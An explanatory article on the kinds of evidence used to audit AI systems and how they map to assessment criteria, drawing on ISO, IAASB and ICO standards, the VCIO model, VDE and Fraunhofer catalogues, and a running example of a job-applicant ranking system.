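# Types of audit evidence for AI systems and how they map to assessment criteria

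## What is audit evidence, and what is it checked against?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation that develops it, against stated criteria. Audit evidence consists of the records, statements and observations on which the auditor bases the reported conclusion. Auditing is far older than AI, and auditors of AI systems borrow much of their vocabulary from two established fields, financial auditing and the auditing of how companies manage quality or their effect on the environment. Both fields have rules about what counts as evidence.

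A hypothetical company has developed a system, now in version 3.2, that ranks job applicants. The company trained it on 200,000 past applications and tested it on 4,000, of which 200 came from members of a minority group. The company tells employers that the system is accurate and fair, and that people oversee it. An auditor has to find out whether these claims are true.

### The parties, the claim and the criteria

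The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the basic terms in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of ISO 19011. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The auditee is the organisation being audited, and the audit client is whoever requests the audit. For the ranking system, the developer is the auditee, and the client could be the developer, an employer considering buying the system, or a regulator.

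A criterion is a requirement that the auditor judges the system against, such as "the developer has documented the origin of the training data". Criteria can come from a published standard, a statute, a contract or the company's own policies. A claim is a statement about the system or its developer that evidence can support or contradict, such as "version 3.2 is accurate". The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can be either. The sentence about training data is a criterion when it states what must be true, and a claim when someone asserts that it is true.

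Either the auditor or another party may do the measuring. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for accountants, published *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) for work on subjects other than company accounts. It remains the general standard for such work, except for sustainability reporting, which now has its own standard, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). ISAE 3000 separates attestation engagements, in which another party has measured the subject against the criteria and the auditor checks the outcome, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. If the developer of the ranking system reports an accuracy figure from its 4,000 test applications and the auditor checks that figure, the work is an attestation engagement. If the auditor designs and runs the test, it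 is a direct engagement. The auditor needs quite different things from the developer in each case, even though the claim may be identical.

### What has to be in place before the audit

ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to establish that certain preconditions hold before accepting an engagement. The two that matter most for AI are that the criteria are suitable and that the auditor expects to be able to obtain the evidence needed for the conclusion. Others concern the form of the work, for instance that it has a rational purpose and leads to a written report. If a precondition fails and the client cannot fix it, the auditor must decline the engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

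The IAASB gives suitable criteria five characteristics: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "The system is fair" falls short on most of them. Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, but two auditors given only the word "fair" could measure entirely different things. Complete criteria leave out no factor that could change a reader's decision, so a fairness criterion that covers men and women but ignores the minority group would be incomplete for an employer who cares about both. Neutrality is at risk when the developer picks the measure, because it can pick one on which its system does well. The board adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, which rules out many of the statements companies make about their AI.

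Auditors may be unable to obtain evidence for ordinary reasons. The IAASB mentions the date of the auditor's appointment, the organisation's document retention policy, poor information systems and restrictions imposed by the responsible party. Suppose the ranking system's developer deletes its records of recruiters' decisions after 30 days. An auditor who arrives in July cannot use them to check whether anyone oversaw the system in March, even if the developer is willing to help.

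Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn these preconditions into a test for single claims. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions such as sending email, but the test also works for other systems. A claim is auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required (which must be obtainable and come from named writers), and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails the test because it specifies none of these. In an ordinary assurance engagement, the policy would be the criteria, the actions and period would be the subject matter, and the records would be the evidence.

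The criteria for the ranking system need some rewriting to pass this test. "Fair" might become "On the 4,000 test applications, version 3.2 shortlists members of the minority group at a rate no more than five percentage points below the rate for everyone else." "People oversee it" might become "Between January and June, a recruiter looked at every application that the system had ranked below the cut-off before the employer sent a rejection." If the criteria also name the required records, an auditor could show either statement to be false. One can still object that equal shortlisting rates are the wrong idea of fairness, but that dispute is about the criterion and is separate from whether the system meets it.

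A claim that a system is "accurate" must also state the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A robustness claim has to name the object, the acceptance criterion (such as a minimum accuracy) and the condition, because evidence gathered under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another. Similarly, good results on applications for office jobs would not show that version 3.2 ranks nursing applicants accurately.

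Making a claim precise enough to audit also narrows it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email", which in auditable form covers only emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of one policy. The auditor's conclusion applies to this narrow version, so readers who remember only the original statement will think the audit established more than it did.

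### Enough evidence, and good enough

Financial auditors assess whether their evidence is sufficient and appropriate. The definitions come from the international standard ISA 500, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, has adopted as *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence and concerns whether there is enough to support the conclusion. Appropriateness measures the quality of evidence, which depends on its relevance (whether it bears on the matter) and reliability (whether the auditor can depend on it).

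An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher and can manage with less where the evidence is of high quality, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Ten policy documents stating that recruiters review every rejection would not show that a recruiter ever did so. Evidence can also be relevant without being reliable, or the reverse. A carefully run test of version 3.1 may be entirely reliable but provide little information about version 3.2, while a sales manager's description of version 3.2 is relevant but a weak basis for believing anything about it.

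Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the claim. A test on 4,000 applications may be enough to support a claim about overall accuracy. The fairness claim, however, depends on the 200 applications from the minority group, and adding 10,000 more from the majority would not strengthen the evidence about that group.

How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on how firm a conclusion the client wants. ISAE 3000 distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. Neither amounts to proof, and the IAASB describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive".

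ISA 500 also covers how auditors obtain evidence. An auditor can inspect a document, watch a procedure, ask a third party for written confirmation, recalculate a figure, independently repeat a procedure (re-performance), analyse whether the relationships between figures are plausible, or ask people questions. Each method has limits. Watching recruiters at work shows the auditor only how they worked that afternoon, and they may be more careful because someone is watching. The FRC warns that questions alone ordinarily do not give enough evidence that a control works. Information that contradicts the auditee's assertions is also evidence, and sometimes missing information is too. For example, if the developer refuses to confirm in writing that recruiters can overrule the ranking, the auditor may use the refusal as evidence. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to work out what further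 steps would resolve the disagreement.

Management-system auditors define audit evidence somewhat differently. ISO counts records, statements of fact and other information as audit evidence only if they are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Accountants also require relevance. Verifiability is a practical test that bears on reliability. For example, an engineer's remark that "we looked into bias and it was fine" may be true, but it is not audit evidence if nobody can check it. ISO addresses quantity by asking for conclusions that are "relevant and sufficient", and it wants auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

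The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500, the accountants' standard on audit evidence, on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December. The IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version, and the existing definitions stand until then. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which today they need only consider, and the draft breaks reliability down into attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This matters for AI audits because developers can hand over thousands of files in a minute. A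 report on version 3.2 in a shared folder becomes evidence only once the auditor has, for example, compared its figures with the output of the tests.

### Six kinds of evidence and three kinds of access

Most of the evidence an auditor requests for an AI system falls into six kinds. Process documents are written policies, procedures, plans and minutes that set out how people should do the work or record how they reached a decision, such as the developer's rules for human review. Model and data documentation describes a model's purpose and performance, and a dataset's origin and contents. Data samples are records from the training or test data, such as a few hundred of the 200,000 past applications. Code and configuration are the programs and settings that prepare the data, train the model and run the finished system. Test results show how the system behaved on chosen inputs, here the 4,000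 test applications. Logs are time-stamped records of events, written while people build or use the system, and could include each time a recruiter overruled the ranking.

An auditor rarely gets all six. Which ones are available depends on the auditor's access, which Owotogbe and colleagues divide into three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. For the ranking system, that means submitting made-up applications, perhaps in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and comparing the ranks. With white-box access, the auditor can also look inside the model, at its parameters (the numbers set in training) and the computations between input and output. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results.

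Nearly all the evidence in the six kinds comes through outside-the-box access rather than white-box access. The parameters of version 3.2, for example, do not show who approved its release or whether recruiters read the applications it ranked low. An auditor with only black-box access is limited to their own tests and whatever the developer has published. How far the auditor can trust material that the developer supplies is a separate problem.

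### Who asks for the evidence

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. An organisation can audit itself, a customer can audit a supplier, and an independent body, usually a certification company or a public authority, can audit either. All three kinds exist for AI. The employer who wants to buy the ranking system may send the developer questions and ask for documents. A certification body wants evidence that the developer follows a standard, and a regulator wants evidence that the developer obeys the law.

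*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI models. These experts would have deep access to non-public information and would act on behalf of users, policymakers, investors and insurers who cannot check the claims themselves. The paper argues that this is needed because published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers that do give outside evaluators this access mostly do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what becomes public.

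The EU AI Act will add to the demand by placing legal requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to Zhao and colleagues, the high-risk requirements are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. Owotogbe and colleagues put the maximum fine for a provider that breaches its obligations at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

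So developers of high-risk systems will have to be able to produce records. Zhao and colleagues find that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, and neither do the drafts on logging, documentation and evaluation that standards bodies were circulating in September 2026.

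## Why is evidence organised by observable?

Once the criteria are settled, an auditor still has to decide what evidence to request from the developer. The law is of limited help, as the AI Act's logging rule shows. Since 2020, German standard-setters have developed an approach that breaks each criterion down into states of affairs that a person can check. They call these observables, and the auditor collects evidence for one observable at a time.

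### The four levels of the VCIO model

The approach goes back to the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group of philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists. Well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed, and nearly all listed values such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The group complained that developers could not tell from these guidelines what to do, and that oversight bodies could not measure whether anyone had done it.

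The VCIO model describes an assessment in terms of values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value. An indicator is a question whose answer shows how far a system meets the criterion. An observable is a state of affairs that answers that question. Most indicators have several possible observables, graded from best to worst, so the answer can be more informative than yes or no.

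The group illustrates the levels with an example about a lake, borrowed from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. The value is water quality. People who drink the water will choose fitness for drinking as the criterion, while people who fish in the lake will care more about whether it feeds the fish. The phosphate level is an indicator for both. Nobody can see water quality directly, but they can measure the phosphate concentration, which is the observable. A low reading is better for the drinkers than for the fishers, so its meaning depends on the criterion.

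### One branch, from transparency to a datasheet

VDE turned the model into a published specification, VDE SPEC 90012, titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote it with a project group that included staff from BASF, SAP, Siemens and several universities. It covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.

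Transparency has four criteria, of which one is the documentation of datasets. Under that criterion stand two indicators. One is the question "Is the data's origin documented?", and the other concerns whether the developer has analysed and documented the characteristics of the data, such as its potential for bias. The possible answers run from A, the best, to G, the worst. For the company that trained its ranking system on 200,000 past job applications, the levels of the data-origin question might look like this:

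| Level | State of the documentation | What the developer of the ranking system might hand over |
|---|---|---|
| A | A structured datasheet with detailed information on the handling of the data, the collector and the collection method | A datasheet that covers all three points for the 200,000 applications |
| B | A structured datasheet with only part of this information | A datasheet that does not explain how employers chose the applications they passed on |
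| C | Incomplete information on the same points, without a structured datasheet | Emails and wiki pages that name the employers and describe some of the cleaning |
| D | Only general information on the origin | A line in a brochure about "real applications from European employers" |
| E, F | No description | |
| G | No documentation | Nothing |

The gap in the level B datasheet could matter a great deal. If employers supplied only the applications of people they had interviewed, version 3.2 was not trained on anyone else's, although it ranks all applicants in use. The auditor can ask the developer about this straight away, because the level A description mentions the collection method.

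A grade is only a description, because Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum and leave buyers, companies and public bodies to decide which level they require. An auditor can pass or fail a developer only once someone sets a requirement, as an employer might by insisting on at least a B for data origin.

The levels on this scale are not clearly defined. Level B describes datasheets "containing few (not all) information", which could cover both a datasheet with one gap and one that is almost empty. The levels also mix format with content. If the developer has complete information about the applications on its wiki but no datasheet, no level fits exactly, since A and B require a datasheet and C describes incomplete information. Other indicators in the specification differ in how many answers they allow. The one on explainability has seven. The one on data protection is whether the organisation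 complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the only answers are yes and no. Compliance with a whole statute is a legal conclusion, and an auditor would need many observables to reach it.

### From the specification to MISSION KI

In November 2025 the model became part of a German quality standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU AI Act. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The work was part of MISSION KI, a federally funded project. The standard is voluntary and intended mostly for start-ups and smaller companies that want to show customers, investors or public buyers that their systems are sound.

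*MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the procedure. A company first describes the system, its purpose and the setting in which it will run. It then does a protection needs analysis, which rates how much each requirement matters for this use, usually as high, moderate or low. Non-discrimination may matter little for a system that distributes electric power, for example, but reliability matters for every system. Next, the company works through a VCIO catalogue with six values, here called quality dimensions: reliability, transparency, non-discrimination, human oversight, data quality and protection, and security against AI-specific attacks. It grades each observable from A to D and documents the evidence for the grade. The required grades depend on the protection needs. An outside check is optional.

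The result applies only to the version the company assessed. It lapses if the company changes the system's purpose or significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions change materially, for example because the incoming data no longer resemble the old data.

The scale has shrunk from seven letters to four. That probably loses little, since many questions in the 2022 specification had fewer than seven answers. The ranking system would most likely fall outside the standard's intended scope, because Annex III of the AI Act covers employment, but its developer could still use the questions.

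It is hard to tell how widely companies use the standard. By February 2026, VDE was advertising evaluations of low-risk systems on its web page *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which refers to the standard. The OECD's entry lists no use cases, but that is weak evidence of low use because users have to submit them.

### What an auditor gains from observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the most basic reason for organising evidence by observable, which is that an auditor usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion. To check a criterion such as "the developer has documented its datasets", an auditor has to know what would count as meeting it. The auditor can find, read and question a datasheet with an entry for the collection method.

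Companies also have no common vocabulary for their internal documents. What one developer calls a datasheet, another may call a "data provenance memo", and a third may keep the same information in a text file next to the code. If the auditor asks the developer of the ranking system for "the datasheet", the developer may truthfully reply that it has none, even though an engineer described the origin of all 200,000 applications on the company wiki. The auditor then records a gap that does not exist. Or the developer may send a file called "Datasheet v3" that lists column names and file sizes but not where the applications came from, and the auditor ticks off the item without learning their origin. The auditor can avoid both mistakes by asking for "whatever shows who collected the applications, how, and what you did to them afterwards".

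Graded observables also help when auditors disagree. If one auditor gives the documentation a B and another gives it a C, the wording of the levels narrows the dispute to whether the file is a structured datasheet and how much it leaves out. They can settle most of that by opening the file together. If they had instead called the documentation "good" and "patchy", the difference could come from reading different files, applying different standards or having different temperaments. Graded observables also let an employer compare the ranking system with a competitor's product, provided that both auditors used the same catalogue.

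Finally, a list of observables makes gaps in the evidence visible. A developer that hands over 3,000 files can seem thorough, and the files themselves don't show what is missing. An auditor who works from a list will notice when no file supports an answer to a question. This works only for questions on the list.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue and its trials

Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* became one of the sources for the MISSION KI standard. Its stated motive is much the same as the AI Ethics Impact Group's: the official guidelines were abstract and contained hardly any concrete requirements. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English version of a 2021 text, divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and human autonomy and control.

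Each dimension contains risk areas. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for standard cases, robustness and uncertainty. For each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives, defines criteria for meeting them, records the measures the developer has taken, and judges whether those measures are enough. The measures fall under four headings: the data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding software, and operation. Finally, the assessor checks for conflicts between dimensions.

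The main difference from VDE SPEC 90012 is that the assessor defines criteria to suit the application instead of choosing among ready-made answers. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a system for analysing job applications needs different requirements from one that inspects car bodies. Tailoring the criteria makes assessments harder to compare.

Researchers in Graz have published two trials of the catalogue. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied it to a system that reads emotions from faces for an interactive art installation. They examined two of the six dimensions. They judged that reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that fairness could not be certified without much more work, because nobody had defined fairness metrics or the groups to compare. The catalogue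 was thorough, and they thought an assessor using it was unlikely to miss anything critical. But it took a long time to apply, contained near-duplicate questions and gave little guidance on how to answer. It also relied so heavily on documents that they considered it almost useless for a project that consists only of code.

This trial was limited because the system's developers had moved on years before and nobody could supply the missing information. The team therefore rebuilt the system, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how they assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions with about 54 per cent accuracy, roughly what the documentation had led the team to expect. Their own tests then showed that the model's average confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its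 chosen answer, was only about 27 per cent. Assigning equal probability to all four emotions would give 25 per cent. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options.

The accuracy figure was correct but omitted something a user would want to know. After the improvements, accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent, and the team concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Because the team was assessing its own work, that conclusion is weaker evidence than the problem it found during the assessment.

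*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which covers job matching, a use close to the ranking system's, reaches a similar view of the catalogue. It describes the process as heavy on documentation but useful for exposing missing material and unclear system boundaries. None of this work shows whether separate auditors would reach the same result. A single team did all the assessing in both Graz trials, so the claim that structured catalogues make audits comparable is plausible but untested.

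### Other ways to organise the evidence

The simplest alternative is to organise evidence by document. The auditor sends a list of titles, the developer returns the files, and both can easily see what has arrived. This suits the developer, which is used to working with files, and it works well where a law or contract fixes a document's title and content. Elsewhere, a document's title may not show what it contains.

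An auditor can also follow the system's life cycle, from data collection through training and testing to daily use. The team that did each stage usually holds its records, so this approach helps the auditor find them and decide whom to interview. Autischer and colleagues found the life cycle overview among the most helpful parts of the Fraunhofer catalogue. But following the life cycle is a poor way to reach a conclusion about a value such as fairness. Whether the ranking system treats the minority group fairly depends on the past applications, the cut-off the developer chose and what recruiters do with the ranking, which belong to three different phases.

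A related option is to group questions by topic. The public audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom did this in their joint guide to auditing machine learning, which puts all questions about data together. The Fraunhofer catalogue spreads them over many subsections. Autischer and colleagues expected the institutions' arrangement to be less repetitive and faster to use, but also to require more expertise, because it gives the auditor less step-by-step guidance.

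Organising evidence by legal requirement suits a regulator, who can check each duty directly. Under the AI Act, an audit file would follow Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But these duties are general, and the European standards meant to turn them into technical requirements were still incomplete when Autischer and colleagues wrote in 2026. An auditor who sorts evidence under "data governance" still has to decide what good data governance looks like. A developer that sells in several countries would also need a separate file for each legal system.

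The strongest alternative is to organise evidence by claim, as in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The developer states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A safety case for the ranking system might begin with "no qualified applicant loses a fair chance because of the ranking" and work down to the error rate on the 4,000 test applications and the records of recruiters' reviews. The great advantage is an explicit argument, which lets readers see why each piece of evidence is supposed to matter and can address dangers specific to this system that no general catalogue includes.

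However, the developer usually writes the safety case and so chooses its claims. Different developers will choose different claims, which makes their systems hard to compare, and a developer can leave out a claim it could not support. With a catalogue of observables, every developer has to answer the same questions, including ones it would rather avoid. The two methods are fairly compatible, because the smallest claims in a safety case have to rest on something an auditor can check.

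An auditor can organise evidence differently for each task. The life cycle helps with locating evidence, observables are most useful for deciding whether a given file answers a given question, and the articles of law help with reporting on the evidence.

### Judgements of value at every level

The AI Ethics Impact Group, which invented the model, concedes the best-known objection to it, that nobody can deduce criteria from values, indicators from criteria or observables from indicators. People have to argue for each choice, and each choice involves a judgement about what matters. In the lake example, someone assessing "water quality" has to decide whether to favour the people who drink the water or the fish. A rating from A to G can hide such choices because it looks like a measurement.

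The data-origin question is a good example. In the group's 2020 version, the best answer was comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. In the 2022 specification, the best answer is a detailed datasheet, and the logging of data collection has moved to a separate question under accountability. A developer with excellent logs but no datasheet would have earned the top grade in 2020 but not in 2022, even with the same data. Larger choices also changed. Environmental sustainability was one of six values in 2020 and became a criterion under fairness in 2022.

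Defenders of the model can reply, with some justification, that every audit involves value judgements. Without a catalogue, the auditor makes them alone and perhaps without noticing. A published scale at least fixes them in advance, applies them to every developer and lets critics challenge the wording.

However, it matters a good deal who writes the scale. The 2020 report called for extensive negotiation with all stakeholders. VDE produced its specification under rules that do not require all stakeholders to take part, and the listed contributors are mainly large companies, universities and technical bodies. The list includes no trade unions or organisations that represent job applicants.

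In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology try to repair the model by adding a level of principles between values and criteria, which turns VCIO into VPCIO. They define a value as a desirable state, such as justice, and a principle as a guide to action, such as respect for autonomy. They think the gap between a vague value and a concrete criterion is too wide, and that principles, on which existing ethics guidelines largely agree, can connect the two. They keep only three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and reclassify transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability as principles.

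The extra level makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the objection remains because someone still has to choose the principles and derive criteria from them. The more useful part of Martin and colleagues' proposal is their argument for adapting the indicators and minimum grades to each use. In one of their invented cases, a robot that searches for people in a radiological emergency detects 95 per cent of people in general but only 50 per cent of people of colour. In another, an entertainment app swaps faces less convincingly when one of the people is not white. Both systems discriminate, but the robot's failure could lead to deaths, so Martin and colleagues suggest giving it far more weight in the overall result.

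If every assessor adapts the level descriptions, however, a B for one system no longer means the same as a B for another, and comparability was one of the main reasons for having levels. A sensible compromise is to keep the descriptions fixed and vary only the grade that a given use requires. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed something close to this in 2020, with a rating that does not depend on context and a separate classification of the risks of each use. The protection needs analysis in the MISSION KI standard follows the same idea.

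### True documents and important questions

Another objection is that many observables concern whether something is documented, not whether the documentation is accurate. The developer of the ranking system could earn an A for data origin with a detailed, well-structured datasheet that is wrong. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that looking only at a company's processes may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, so it combined questions about processes with questions about the system itself.

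Some observables do go beyond paperwork. In VDE SPEC 90012, the question about whether a person can take over from the system has a top level for developers that have tested the handover across the full range of operation, and a lower level for those that have never tested it. Even here, the auditor may see only a record that someone ran a test. More importantly, an observable specifies what the auditor has to find out but leaves open how. For the datasheet, the auditor could ask one of the named employers to confirm what it supplied, and lower the grade if the answer does not match. The reliability of a grade therefore depends on how the auditor checked the evidence, so an audit report should state both the grade and the check.

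The Graz trial of 2026 complicates this reply a little. The documented accuracy was roughly right, so checking it would not have revealed the system's weakness, which the team found by measuring something else. Autischer and colleagues conclude that testing and documentation complement each other. Their case also suggests that a catalogue needs observables for more than one kind of failure.

That leads to the worry that checkable matters will crowd out important ones, because a developer with limited time will work on whatever is graded. The public audit institutions list focusing too much on numerical metrics, and too little on compliance and fairness, among the risks of machine learning projects, and audits can go wrong in the same way. An auditor can easily establish whether a datasheet names the collector of the 200,000 applications. Whether past hiring decisions are a good guide to whom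 an employer should hire now matters more to the applicants, but is much harder to establish.

Observables need not be numbers, which helps somewhat. Hauschke and Hildebrandt include questions about whether affected people helped to shape the explanations they receive, and about working conditions in the supply chain. A protection needs analysis can also direct attention to what matters most before grading starts. But the people who set the thresholds can still set them so that the result doesn't show an important problem. In the second Graz trial, the improved model was only 46 per cent accurate for people aged 70 and over, against more than 68 per cent for younger people. The team recorded the gap but passed the system on fairness, because it could find no further training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. It added that other uses would require a fix before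 certification. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but an auditor assessing a system that ranks job applicants should report such a gap prominently, whatever the grade and whether or not the catalogue has a question about it.

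## What do written process documents show?

Process documents are the easiest evidence for a developer to hand over. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates policies and organisation charts as low to medium in sensitivity, and code, logs and model evaluations as high. An auditor of the job-applicant ranking system can therefore expect to receive written procedures long before getting access to the model.

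Some of these documents only describe how people are supposed to work. A policy states what the organisation intends, a procedure sets out the steps, and role descriptions assign those steps to people. A test plan specifies what the developer will measure, a change procedure specifies who must approve a new version, and an incident procedure lists whom staff should alert when something goes wrong. A developer could write all of these quickly, before anyone had followed them.

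Other process documents, most obviously minutes, record what people thought or decided on a particular date. An impact assessment describes whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the developer plans to do about it. A risk register lists known risks. In the sample register that Gomez and colleagues drew up, each risk has a rating, a trend and a space for the quarter in which someone last assessed it. These dates help an auditor judge whether the register is in use, since one whose dates are all two years old probably isn't.

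### The ICO's request list

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom and audits organisations whose AI systems use personal data. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists more than 90 items for an organisation to supply before the auditors visit. The index gives no reasons for requesting them, but most fall into eight groups based on what they are meant to show.

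| Group | Examples from the index | What the documents are meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Organisation charts, job descriptions, minutes from several levels of the business | Particular people are responsible, and senior managers discuss the subject |
| Rules for daily work | Data protection and security policies, system operating procedures, training materials | The organisation has decided how staff should work and has told them |
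| Risks and trade-offs | Risk registers, data protection impact assessments, records of trade-off decisions | Someone considered possible harms and chose how to deal with them |
| Changes and releases | Product release process, change management policy, change logs | Nobody can alter the system without approval |
| Data handling | Data flow maps, labelling process, retention schedule | The organisation knows what data it holds and controls its quality |
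| Testing | Plans and results for accuracy, bias and human review | The organisation measured the system against a plan |
| Outside parties | Supplier contracts and checks, privacy notices, procedures for individuals' requests | Suppliers accept obligations, and people learn how the organisation uses their data |
| Security, incidents and audits | Access control policy, breach log, internal and external audit reports | The organisation looks for problems and deals with them |

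The ICO's audit toolkit gives reasons for some of these requests. Assigned roles should lead to clearly defined oversight, and outside audits matter because an organisation that relies on its own reviews can develop blind spots. The index reflects the ICO's job, with several entries on consent and none on robustness, so an auditor with other criteria would have to add to it.

Many items in the index come in pairs: a breach policy and a breach log, a change policy and change logs, a retention schedule and destruction certificates, a plan for testing human review and the reports from those tests. The first document in each pair describes what should happen, and the second should contain signs that it did.

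### Design and operation

A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a problem. Auditors ask whether it would work if everyone followed it, and whether people did follow it over the period being audited. Gomez and colleagues call the first design effectiveness and the second operational effectiveness. The ICO's *A guide to AI audits* uses the same division in describing how auditors check that appropriate policies are in place, verify that staff follow them and test whether the controls are adequate.

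Suppose the developer of the ranking system gives every employer a procedure that requires a recruiter to review each application below the cut-off before the employer sends a rejection. The auditor can find some faults in this design without observing any reviews. For example, the software might send the rejection automatically if nobody has acted within 48 hours, so some applicants would get no review even if every recruiter were diligent. Or one recruiter might receive 400 such applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

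A sound design can still fail in operation. For example, the software might block every rejection until a recruiter clicks "reviewed", but a colleague covering for a recruiter who is ill could select the whole list and click once. An auditor who read only the written procedure would not learn that this had happened.

An auditor can judge the design of a process from one version of a document, but the process operates over months. If the claim covers January to June and the procedure is dated May, the auditor needs to see which rule applied before then. The earlier rule may be in the file's version history or in a copy the employer kept.

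### Testing the rule about rejections

To test operation, the auditor needs the cooperation of at least one employer, because the recruiters work there and not at the developer.

The auditor starts by reading the procedure and listing the records each review should leave. If the rule works as described, every rejected application should have an entry with the recruiter's name, the decision and the time of the review, which should be before the rejection email was sent. A procedure that leaves no record is hard to test, which is a fault in its design.

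The auditor next interviews several recruiters separately and asks each to describe what they did with the last application they reviewed. Questions about exceptions, such as what happens during holidays or when 300 people apply for one job, tend to be more productive than questions about the rule. If a recruiter says "we only open the borderline ones", that contradicts the procedure, and the auditor should take it seriously because the recruiter had little to gain from saying it. A word-for-word recital of the procedure is much weaker evidence. Interviews do not establish whether the control works, but they help the auditor decide what to check.

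Then the auditor follows one case from start to finish, which is called a walkthrough. The auditor, not the employer, picks an application that arrived on 12 March and traces its arrival, rank, place in the recruiter's queue, review, decision and email. A walkthrough often corrects the auditor's picture of the process. For example, the auditor might find that applications with missing fields never enter the queue, so the employer rejects those applicants without a recruiter seeing their applications. But the auditor can learn almost nothing about the thousands of other applications from one case.

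In the last step, the auditor has to sample the rejection emails and look for the review behind each one. A sample from the list of completed reviews couldn't reveal a missing review, since every case on that list has one. The sample of emails should cover all six months, including the weeks when the usual recruiter was away. Its size depends on how rare a failure the auditor wants to be able to detect.

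Suppose the auditor draws 60 rejections. Of these, 57 have a review recorded before the rejection email, two have one recorded a day after it, and one has no recorded review. If the recorded times are right, the two late reviews disprove the claim that a recruiter reviewed *every* application before rejection. The missing record is more ambiguous, because the recruiter may have reviewed the application on paper or the software may have failed to save the record. The auditor should look into all three cases. If they fall in the same week in April, the likely cause is the recruiter's absence, and a check of that week will show how many other applicants it affected.

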